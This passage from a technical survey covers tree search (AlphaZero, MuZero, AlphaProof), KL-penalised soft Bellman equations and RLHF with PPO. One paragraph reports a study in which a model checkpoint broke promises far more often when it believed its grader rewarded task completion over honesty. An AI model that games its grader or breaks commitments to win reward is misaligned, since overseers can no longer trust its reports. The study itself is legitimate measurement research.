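Shah and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The proof requires large deviations from the average to be exponentially rare, and one step assumes that the simulations in a tree are independent, which they are not. They proved convergence for a different bonus, proportional to N(s)^¼/√N(s,a). With n simulations, the expected error at the root is at most γ^H ε₀ plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. Their theorem requires bounded rewards, a finite set of actions and deterministic transitions. Later work extended such results to random transitions, according to the literature review in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). AlphaZero's bonus also uses powers of the visit counts instead of a logarithm, but the powers differ, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

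Averaging also has an advantage over taking the maximum when the values are noisy. Traditional chess programs back up the best value for whichever player is to move, a method called minimax. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax carries the network's largest errors up to the root, whereas errors in an average tend to cancel. Minimax's error is the same maximisation bias that affects Q-learning. Kocsis and Szepesvári had seen a similar effect on artificial game trees, where random sampling with minimax backups chose the wrong move more often than random sampling with averages, although it would eventually have found the right one. The number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves, about the same as for alpha-beta search, the standard exact method.

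### Search results as training targets

AlphaZero starts with random network weights and learns only from games against itself. In each position it runs 800 simulations and picks a move with probability proportional to the visit counts. At the end of the game it has three items for every position: the position s, the search's visit shares π(a), and the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training minimises

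(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log P(s,a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the prior towards the visit shares. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, describes this loop as approximate policy iteration. The search improves on the network's policy, and the games measure how good the improved policy is. The iteration is approximate because the network learns only from positions that came up in play.

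The value target z is a Monte Carlo return, so training avoids the long chain of learned targets that Park blames for the failures of Q-learning on long tasks. AlphaZero bootstraps only within the search, where it uses v to estimate the game's outcome instead of playing to the end.

The loop may never visit a good move that has a very low prior, and the network would then never learn that the move was good. Suppose a move has a prior of 0.001 and an initial Q of 0, while the best alternative has a Q of 0.5. With c at 1.5, the move gets its first visit only after more than 100,000 simulations. AlphaGo Zero therefore replaced a quarter of the prior at the root with random noise during training, so that any move might be tried.

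### Matches, and the network without search

After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each game, with one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days of training) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 44 million games generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In the matches, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time.

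These matches don't show how much of the strength came from search, but the AlphaGo Zero paper compares that program with and without it. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the full program scored 5,185 with five seconds per move. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts that more than 1,500 points above the best human players. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, scored 3,055. If the scale holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which scored 3,144 with search.

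Search also affected what the network learned. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting training.

### Search as policy optimisation with a penalty

AlphaZero's designers chose the selection rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let q(a) be the search's current action values and y a probability distribution over actions. The visit shares track the y that maximises

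Σ_a q(a) y(a) − λ KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (K + N),

where N is the number of visits, K is the number of actions, and KL(P, y) = Σ_a P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)) measures how far y is from the prior. The search thus balances high values against staying close to the network's policy. As the visits accumulate, λ shrinks roughly like c/√N and the values count for more.

The solution is y(a) = λP(a)/(α − q(a)), where α makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the worked example, λ is 1.5 × 4/18, or one third, and the solution gives target shares of about 0.635 for action 1 and 0.365 for action 2. The visit shares, with one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero, are 12/18 and 6/18, or 0.667 and 0.333. Action 2 is below its target share, and the selection rule picks it. Grill and colleagues proved that the selected action never has more than its target share.

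The order of the two distributions inside KL affects how much probability a bad action keeps. Fine-tuning of language models normally uses KL(y, P), for which the solution is proportional to P(a) exp(q(a)/λ). For the text A, with rewards rescaled as before and λ = 0.1, that formula gives the worse token a probability of 0.04%, while AlphaZero's reversed order gives it 8.9%. In AlphaZero's search, a bad move with a high prior therefore keeps a noticeable share of the visits for a long time.

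Grill and colleagues then replaced the visit shares with the exact solution when choosing moves, searching and training. They tested this on a smaller version of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the modified version did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, and the two performed comparably from about 24 simulations on. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from the better training target. Visit shares are a crude target in that case because five visits cannot represent a fine-grained distribution over as many as 18 actions.

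### MuZero: searching with a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. For most problems outside board games, nobody can supply such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced them with a neural network.

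MuZero's first network turns the recent screens or board positions into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second network predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from a hidden state and an action. A third predicts the prior and the value from any hidden state. The search works as in AlphaZero, except that its backups include intermediate rewards and a discount. The program gets legal moves from the real environment only at the root.

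Training unrolls the model for five steps along a recorded game and compares its predicted rewards, values and priors with the observed rewards, the value targets and the search's visit shares. The hidden state only has to support these predictions, so the network need not use capacity on details that matter only for reconstructing the screen. In board games the value target is still the final result. Atari games can last 30 minutes, so for them MuZero uses an n-step target that ends with the value from a later search, which brings bootstrapping back into training.

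Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where a human tester scores 100%. R2D2, a descendant of DQN and the best earlier program, reached 1,921% with almost twice as much play. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same size with R2D2's Q-learning objective and no search. They tested it only on Ms. Pac-Man, where it learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

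Longer searches helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept improving with up to 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with about 0.1 seconds, and it did as well as AlphaZero, which used the true rules. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model is less accurate in Atari. A deeper search feeds the model's predictions back into the model more often, so prediction errors can accumulate even if the search itself is perfect.

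### AlphaProof: search with a proof checker

Mathematics in a formal language has exact rules, like a board game. In one such language, the programming language Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system modelled on AlphaZero that proves theorems in Lean. The state is what remains to be proved. An action is a tactic, a Lean command such as one that starts a proof by induction. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the new state, and it reports when nothing is left to prove. A network with about 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates values. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so the value of a state is minus the estimated number of steps still needed.

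Proofs require one change to the backup, because induction splits a statement into two parts and both must be proved. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a set of reading notes on AlphaProof, describes a special node for such splits, which passes up the value of the hardest part. If one part needs 3 more tactics and the other 12, the node's value is −12. The recursion then resembles that of a two-player game in which the program chooses the tactic and an imaginary opponent chooses which part the program must prove.

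AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and trained on them before answering. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest in the competition. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the computation took days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

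The checker matters because search favors whatever scores highest, even when the score is wrong. If a learned judge sometimes accepted false proofs, a long search would tend to find them. Lean rules out false proofs of the statement it receives, but if the problem was mistranslated, a valid proof can still be of the wrong theorem. Geometry proofs can be checked with similar exactness. TongGeometry, the system in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026), uses guided search both to find new theorems and to prove them.

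### Returning to the same position

Besides a model and a reliable outcome, tree search needs to visit the same positions many times. A chess program can do this easily by copying the board. A robot that has dropped a cup cannot go back to the moment before, so it can search only in a simulator or a learned model. If an action can lead at random to thousands of different states, the search seldom sees the same state twice and has no statistics to guide its next choice. Kocsis and Szepesvári note that in this case their method does no better than sampling actions uniformly.

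The number of actions matters for the same reason. With 30 legal moves, 800 simulations are enough to try every move and return to the best ones. With a language model's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 800 simulations could try at most 0.6% of the possible next tokens. Tree search over ordinary text, which a later section covers, therefore has to rely on the model's own probabilities to narrow the choice. It also usually has no checker like Lean to score the result.

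## The Bellman equation with a penalty for leaving a reference model

AlphaZero's search balances high values against staying close to the network's own policy. Developers make a similar trade-off when they fine-tune language models. A model trained only to maximize reward can lose its earlier fluency, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model. With this penalty, an average replaces the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation, and the best policy in each state has an explicit formula.

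### The penalty

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that also describes AlphaZero's search, but with the policy first. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref in state s, it is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_a π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ],

with natural logarithms. In the two-token example, the reference model follows A with another A 90% of the time. A policy that picks A or B with equal probability there has a divergence of 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. With the two distributions in AlphaZero's order, the result is 0.37. The divergence is infinite if the policy ever uses a token to which the reference model gives probability zero.

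The divergence is never negative. Since log x ≤ x − 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ π log(π_ref/π), is at most Σ π(π_ref/π − 1) = Σ π_ref − Σ π = 0. The divergence is zero only if π and π_ref are the same.

Training then maximises the average over prompts of

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)),

the form that Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, give for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The number β sets the price of departing from the reference model. Always writing AB, the best output in the example, earns a reward of 2. But the reference model writes AB only 5% of the time, so the divergence is log(1/0.05), or 3.0. At β = 1 the total is −1.0, which is worse than leaving the reference model unchanged and earning 0.6. At β = 0.25 the total is 1.25.

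This divergence compares whole responses, but a Bellman equation needs a penalty for each step. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence between two models' responses is exactly the expected sum of their divergences at each token. The objective is therefore a sum over steps again, and Bellman's principle of optimality applies.

### From a maximum to a log-average

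Let Q(s,a) be the reward for token a plus the value of the text that results, with all later penalties already subtracted. The value of state s is the best achievable balance between Q and the penalty for the current token:

V(s) = max_π Σ_a π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ].

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, a paper on planning in the brain, solves this maximisation by rearranging it into a KL divergence. Writing Q as β log exp(Q/β) turns the bracket into

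−β log [ π(a|s) / ( π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) ) ].

Averaged over π, this would be −β times a KL divergence if the terms π_ref exp(Q/β) summed to 1. Their actual sum is Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β). Dividing each term by Z(s) makes them a probability distribution, and adding β log Z(s) compensates for the division:

V(s) = max_π { β log Z(s) − β KL( π, π_ref exp(Q/β) / Z(s) ) }.

The policy appears only in the divergence, which is at best zero. The maximum is therefore β log Z(s), and the policy that reaches it is the distribution inside the divergence:

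V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β),

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β ).

These formulas and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] make up the soft Bellman equation, and V is called the soft value. Computing V means exponentiating the action values, averaging the results with the reference model's probabilities as weights, and taking the logarithm. Solving the second formula for Q − V gives β log(π*/π_ref), which is the starting point of Direct Preference Optimization, covered in a later section.

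As β approaches 0, the largest action value dominates the sum, so the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum. If the best action has probability p under the reference model, the soft value falls short of the maximum by at most β log(1/p). As β grows, exp(Q/β) gets close to 1 + Q/β, so the soft value approaches the average of Q under the reference model. In these two limits, the equation becomes the Bellman equations from the first section for an optimal policy and for a fixed policy, respectively.

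The exponential form depends on the choice of divergence. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that, within a broad family of divergences, only the KL divergence yields the reference distribution multiplied by an exponential. Some others yield power laws, which can leave more probability on bad actions or assign some of them zero probability.

### The two-token example at two penalties

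Backward induction again starts with the second token. After A, another A earns 0 and B earns 2. At β = 1,

V(A) = log(0.9 × e⁰ + 0.1 × e²) = 0.494.

Both tokens give a reward of 1 after B, so V(B) = 1 at every β. The value of the empty text is log(0.5 × e^0.494 + 0.5 × e¹) = 0.779, and the best policy picks A first with probability 0.5 × e^(0.494 − 0.779) = 0.376.

| β | V(A) | V(B) | V(start) | Probability of A first | Probability of B after A |
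|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.494 | 1 | 0.779 | 0.376 | 0.451 |
| 0.25 | 1.425 | 1 | 1.294 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| Near 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy starts with A less often than the reference model does, even though the output with the highest reward starts with A. Writing B after A gives a reward of 2, but the reference model rarely does so, and the penalty for making it common offsets most of the gain. V(A) equals V(B) at β = 1/log 9, or about 0.455. When β is below this value, the optimal policy starts with A more often than the reference model does.

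Only the ratio of reward to β affects the policy, so doubling every reward and β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The arbitrary constants in a fitted reward model don't affect the policy either.

### Token choices and whole outputs

The same derivation works if a whole response counts as one action. The best distribution over responses is then

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

the tilted distribution, where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Tan and Hong point out that this solution follows from the objective alone, whichever algorithm does the training. An actual training run may stop well short of it.

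| Output | Reward | Reference model | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0.45 | 0.207 | 0.003 |
| AB | 2 | 0.05 | 0.170 | 0.843 |
| BA | 1 | 0.25 | 0.312 | 0.077 |
| BB | 1 | 0.25 | 0.312 | 0.077 |
| Average reward | | 0.6 | 0.963 | 1.840 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | | 0 | 0.184 | 2.187 |

Choosing token by token gives exactly these probabilities. At β = 1, the policy picks A first with probability 0.376 and then B with probability 0.451, and the product is 0.170. Subtracting the penalty from the average reward gives the value of the empty text, 0.963 − 0.184 = 0.779.

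The agreement holds for responses of any length. When transitions are deterministic, the optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by exp((r + V(s′) − V(s))/β). Over a whole response, the values telescope, because the value added at one token is subtracted at the next. Only the total reward and the value of the prompt, V(x), remain, and exp(V(x)/β) is the constant Z(x).

The values cancel in the product, but they are still needed to choose each token. If a model adjusted each token only for its immediate reward, it would keep choosing A as the first token half the time in the example, because that token has no reward, and would adjust only the second token. At β = 1 it would write AB with probability 0.225 instead of 0.170, and AA with probability 0.275 instead of 0.207. It would start with A too often because its choice of first token would not account for the lower value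 of continuing from A.

### Origins in control theory

*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) introduced a class of problems in which a controller directly changes the probabilities of the next state. The penalty is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from P, the probabilities without control. In Todorov's interpretation, the process "likes to behave according to P but can be paid" to behave differently. Before each step the controller offers a price for every possible next state, and the KL divergence is the expected payment. A language model without tools fits this class because its state is the text so far, so choosing a token also chooses the next state.

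Todorov's main result is that exponentiating the values makes the Bellman equation linear. With z(s) = exp(V(s)/β) and deterministic transitions, the soft equation becomes

z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) z(s′),

with no maximum or logarithm. In the example at β = 1, z is 1.64 after A and 2.72 after B, and its value at the start is simply their average, 2.18. Todorov used this property to turn shortest-path problems into eigenvector problems, for which fast methods exist. It also led to Z-learning, which estimates z from sampled steps much as Q-learning estimates Q. In grid-world tests the two learned equally fast on a small problem, and Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one.

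For text, linearity lets us estimate the value of a prompt by averaging exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference model. This is difficult when β is small. At β = 0.25, the response AB accounts for 84% of the average, but ten samples contain no AB 60% of the time. In those cases the estimated value is at most 1, while the true value is 1.294.

A second line of work began with the reverse problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled drivers' routes with a probability distribution that allows for imperfect choices. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) derived a soft recursion for environments with random outcomes, and noted that replacing its soft maximum with an ordinary maximum gives Bellman's value iteration. The paper tested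 the method on five simulated helicopter flights by a noisy controller trying to hover. An earlier method, which looked for rewards that would make the flights optimal, produced a poor controller because no rewards fit such flights exactly. The soft model's controller did at least as well as the demonstrations.

Later theorists placed these results in a general theory of Markov decision processes with a penalty on the policy. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) credits Neu, Jonsson and Gómez with developing the entropy-based case in 2017, and Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin with extending it to other penalties in 2019.

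### Sequence scores and next-token scores

Blondel and colleagues, in a paper revised in January 2026, derive the soft Bellman equation without starting from a decision problem. They compare two ways of defining a distribution over text. An energy-based model gives every complete response a score R and makes its probability proportional to exp(R). The tilted distribution has this form, with R equal to r/β plus the reference model's log-probability. An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, instead gives each possible next token a score q, called a logit, and normalises these scores into probabilities at each step.

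The two are connected by the chain rule of probability, which writes the probability of a sequence as a product of next-token probabilities. Take the tilted probabilities at β = 1. AA and AB sum to 0.376, which is the probability of starting with A. Dividing AB's 0.170 by 0.376 gives 0.451, the probability of B after A. On longer texts the procedure sums out the last token, divides, and moves back one token at a time. The logarithm of each sum of exponentiated scores is the soft value of the text so far, so the recursion is

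q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′), with V(s′) = log Σ_a′ exp q(s′,a′).

Here r(s,a) is the part of the sequence score assigned to token a, β is 1, and the scores already include the reference model. When a is the end-of-text token, there is no V(s′) term. The map from r to q can be inverted using r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(s′). Blondel and colleagues prove that this map is one-to-one and that matching tables of token rewards and next-token scores define the same distribution over responses.

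Recovering rewards from next-token scores takes far less computation than the reverse. For a response of T tokens, it takes about T times the vocabulary size in operations, or 12.8 million for 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000. Computing the scores from rewards by the recursion requires visiting every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

This bears on a dispute about whether a model trained to predict the next token can plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that the training objective is short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues reply that, if a model can represent arbitrary next-token scores, the objective's minimum is the correct distribution over whole sequences, whose first-token probabilities already account for every continuation. They attribute planning failures to the difficulty of reaching that minimum. Their result shows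 that the objective permits lookahead, but it cannot show how much lookahead a particular trained network has.

A network of limited size will get the scores somewhat wrong. Blondel and colleagues prove that if no next-token score is off by more than ε, the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model's is at most 2Tε. Each of the T tokens adds at most 2ε. The guarantee is weak for long texts, since an error of 0.01 over 500 tokens allows a divergence of 10. It also depends on the largest error on any possible text, including texts that almost never occur. In the two-token example, the model that adjusts only for immediate rewards has a divergence of 0.03, while the bound is about 1.

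Blondel and colleagues checked the theory on problems small enough to enumerate all 4,096 or 65,536 possible sequences, using Transformers with about 3,600 or 77,000 parameters. The sequence-scoring and next-token models approached the same minimum loss at nearly the same speed. The next-token model's scores also approached those the map computes from the sequence model. When almost all the probability lay on one sequence, the distributions could match while the scores remained far apart, so the bound again overstated the error. These experiments confirm the mathematics but don't test whether large models learn long-range values from realistic data.

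### Easy scores, hard continuations

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some distributions no reasonably small next-token model exists. The proof uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one for every formula.

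In Lin and colleagues' distribution, each string consists of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A string's score depends only on its length and is zero if the assignment is wrong, so a simple program can compute it. The next-token probabilities are harder to compute. For any formula, Lin and colleagues build a related one that always has a solution, and that has a solution starting with "true" exactly when the original formula is satisfiable. We can therefore tell whether the original is satisfiable by checking whether "true" has a nonzero probability of coming after the related formula, so a model with correct next-token probabilities would solve every satisfiability problem.

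The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which most complexity theorists believe. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. P/poly is the class of problems that programs can solve in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input length) with the help of stored information of polynomial size, which corresponds to a network's parameters. Under this assumption, the required model size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, no matter how much data or computation goes into training. Approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor is also impossible, even for distributions in which every string has nonzero probability.

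For some scores, therefore, no shortcut avoids the exponential computation in Blondel and colleagues' map, so the problem isn't only a weakness of backward induction. The two results are compatible because the one-to-one map is between tables of unlimited size, while Lin and colleagues ask what fits into a compact model. Their worst-case result doesn't show that rewards for helpful answers or good summaries are this hard.

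Soft values can be hard to compute when β is small. Suppose the reference model guesses a formula's 100 true-or-false values at random, and a correct assignment earns a reward of 1. If exactly one assignment is correct, the penalty for always writing it is β log 2¹⁰⁰, or about 69β. At β = 1, the formula's soft value is almost zero whether or not a solution exists. At β = 0.01, it is 0.31 if there is one solution and 0 if there is none, so computing it requires determining whether a solution exists. AlphaProof faces a similar difficulty because Lean can check a finished proof quickly, but a network has to estimate the value of a partial one.

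Lin and colleagues show that hidden text can get around the limit. A model can easily write a hidden assignment and then a formula that the assignment satisfies, although the probability of any one formula, summed over all hidden texts, may be very hard to compute. This does not solve the problem when a user supplies the formula, because a model that reads it and then reasons for a polynomial number of tokens still does only a polynomial amount of work.

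### Every model is optimal for some reward

The inverse map from next-token scores to rewards applies to any language model. Let π be a model that gives every response a positive probability, as the standard softmax output does, and let π_ref be any other such model. Define the reward

r(x,y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

Tilting π_ref by this reward multiplies each probability by π/π_ref, which gives π. So π is the optimal policy for this reward, however π was obtained.

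For example, suppose a model in the two-token problem picks each token by tossing a coin, so it writes every output with probability 0.25. At β = 1, its implied reward is log(0.25/0.45), or −0.59, for AA, 1.61 for AB, and 0 for BA and BB. The model picks tokens at random, even though this reward could be used to describe it as pursuing AB and avoiding AA. An untrained network with random weights also has an implied reward.

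The implied reward also depends on the reference model and β used to compute it, with β setting its scale, even though the fine-tuned model's behaviour stays the same. Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe a related difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many reward functions fit the same observed behaviour, and some of them would lead to different behaviour in situations the demonstrations never reached.

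A language model's implied reward is therefore no evidence that the model represents or pursues a reward. That evidence has to come from experiments. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke a promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

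### When the environment is random

Token choices match the tilted distribution only because the policy determines everything that happens. Suppose instead that an action leads to a fair coin toss that gives a reward of 2 or 0. The soft Bellman equation, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)], averages over the outcomes before any exponential is taken, so the gamble has value 1.

Applying the tilted distribution to whole trajectories also reweights the coin, as if the policy could change its odds. At β = 1, the reweighted coin lands on 2 with probability 0.88, and the gamble receives a value of log(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁰), or 1.43. The value rises to 1.83 at β = 0.25 and approaches 2, the value of winning for certain, as β approaches 0. An ordinary policy can only decide whether to gamble, but Todorov's controller could change the coin's odds. At β = 1, it would win 1.76 on average and incur a penalty of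 0.33, which leaves 1.43.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes how the mistake arises when researchers treat control as a problem of inferring which actions a trajectory probably contained, given that it went well. A trajectory can go well because of good luck as well as good actions, so in random environments, conditioning on success gives policies that take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also attributes the problem to inferred transition probabilities that are biased towards favourable outcomes. Levine's remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and optimise only the policy, which restores the soft Bellman equation.

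Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories causes a related error. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and Gleave and Toyer explain that this objective rewards the environment's randomness as well as the policy's. A fair coin toss in the environment would add log 2, or 0.69, to the objective. Causal entropy, used in the 2010 paper by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, counts only the randomness of the actions, given what the decision-maker knows at the time. The two approaches agree when transitions are deterministic, as they are in ordinary text generation.

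It does matter for language models that use tools. When a model calls a search engine or runs a program, the next state contains text that the model did not choose. Suppose a model can answer from memory for a guaranteed reward of 1.2, or query an unreliable server that leads to a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability. The reference model chooses each option half the time, and β is 0.25. The correct policy queries the server 31% of the time. A policy computed as if the server's replies were the model's own tokens queries it 92% of the time and gets an average reward of 1.02, less than the reference model's 1.1.

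The KL penalty causes no such problem because the tool's probabilities are the same under both models and cancel in the ratio π/π_ref. But the telescoping argument needs a correction, because after a random step V(s′) can differ from the expected value used in Q, and the difference stays in the sum. In the coin toss, this difference is +1 or −1. The differences average to zero over many runs, but in a single transcript they can make a lucky tool call look like a good decision.

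## RLHF with PPO: a learned critic, its removal and its return

The tilted distribution defines the best policy under the penalty, but it can't be computed by listing and reweighting every possible response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works towards that policy by sampling. A language model generates responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Each response gets a single score, so early systems also trained a critic to help divide the credit among its tokens. The critic is a network that estimates the value of the text so far after each token. Most open-source developers dropped the critic in 2025, but several teams brought it back in 2026.

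### InstructGPT's training loop

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. As Long Ouyang and colleagues described it, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, which produced the reference model, and trained a reward model on human comparisons. The final stage repeated these steps:

1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model gives each finished response a score R(x,y).
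3. Each token receives the reward −β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], the penalty for departing from the reference model. The last token also receives the score.
4. The critic predicts the value V(s) of every prefix, meaning the prompt plus the text up to some token.
5. The program turns the rewards and predictions into an advantage for each token and updates the policy with them. It also moves the critic's predictions closer to the rewards that followed.

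The token rewards add up to the score minus the penalty for the whole response. The expected total is the penalised objective from the previous section, so the loop approximates the tilted distribution. The critic, however, estimates values for the current policy, not the optimal one. These values should satisfy the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, and the correct values change each time the policy does.

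Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this method to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### The policy gradient

To improve the policy, a program needs to know how the average reward J changes with the network's parameters. The policy gradient gives the answer:

∇J = E[ Σ_t A_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) ].

Here ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make token a_t more probable. The advantage A_t determines whether to raise or lower that probability, and how strongly.

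The formula comes from differentiating the average reward, which is Σ_y π(y|x) R(x,y) if we ignore the penalty. Because ∇π = π ∇ log π, the gradient is the average of R(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Computing the gradient doesn't require differentiating the reward model, so the reward could also come from a person or a test suite.

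This version uses the raw reward where the formula has the advantage. Subtracting a number b, called a baseline, from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the token chosen. This is because the average of b ∇ log π over tokens is b times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero since the total probability is always 1. But a baseline can remove most of the noise. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and they earn 11 and 10. If its only parameter is the difference between the two logits, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better token and −0.5 for the other. Without a baseline, each sample contributes either 5.5 or −5, so it takes many samples to estimate the mean of 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, every sample contributes exactly 0.25.

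The value V(s) is a natural baseline, since it is what the policy earns from that text on average.

### The one-step error and generalised advantage estimation

In text generation, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy sets V(s) equal to the average of r + V(s′) over the policy's next tokens. For one particular token, the two sides differ by

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s).

This is the TD error from the section on Q-learning, without the maximum. If the critic is exact, δ is the token's advantage, and at the penalised optimum it is zero for every token. In the two-token example at β = 1, the optimal policy chooses A first with probability 0.376, compared with 0.5 under the reference model. The token reward is −log(0.376/0.5) = 0.285 and the value after A is 0.494. Their sum is 0.779, which equals the value of the empty text, so δ is zero.

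Real critics are not exact, so δ contains their errors. The alternative is the Monte Carlo estimate, which subtracts V(s) from the total reward that actually followed. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, mixes the two with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the formula is

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, only the one-step error remains, so the estimate bootstraps fully from the critic. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus V(s_t).

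As an example, a three-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no penalty. The critic's values before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Group average of 0.5, no critic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

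The second token may have been a mistake from which the third recovered, or the value of 0.2 may be wrong. If the text through token 2 actually leads to success 90% of the time, the true advantage of token 2 is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. With λ = 0, the estimate is −0.4 in every sample, and collecting more samples doesn't help. With λ = 1, it is 0.4 after a success and −0.6 after a failure, which averages to the correct 0.3. A low λ therefore reduces noise but adds bias when the critic's values are wrong.

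With a fixed λ below 1, the final reward also has less influence on the first token's advantage as the response gets longer. At λ = 0.95, the final reward of a 1,000-token response reaches the first token with a weight below 10⁻²², so the first token's advantage depends almost entirely on the critic. Recent systems set λ = 1 − 1/(αH) for a response of H tokens, where α is a constant. The final reward then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, whatever the length. This weight is 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5.

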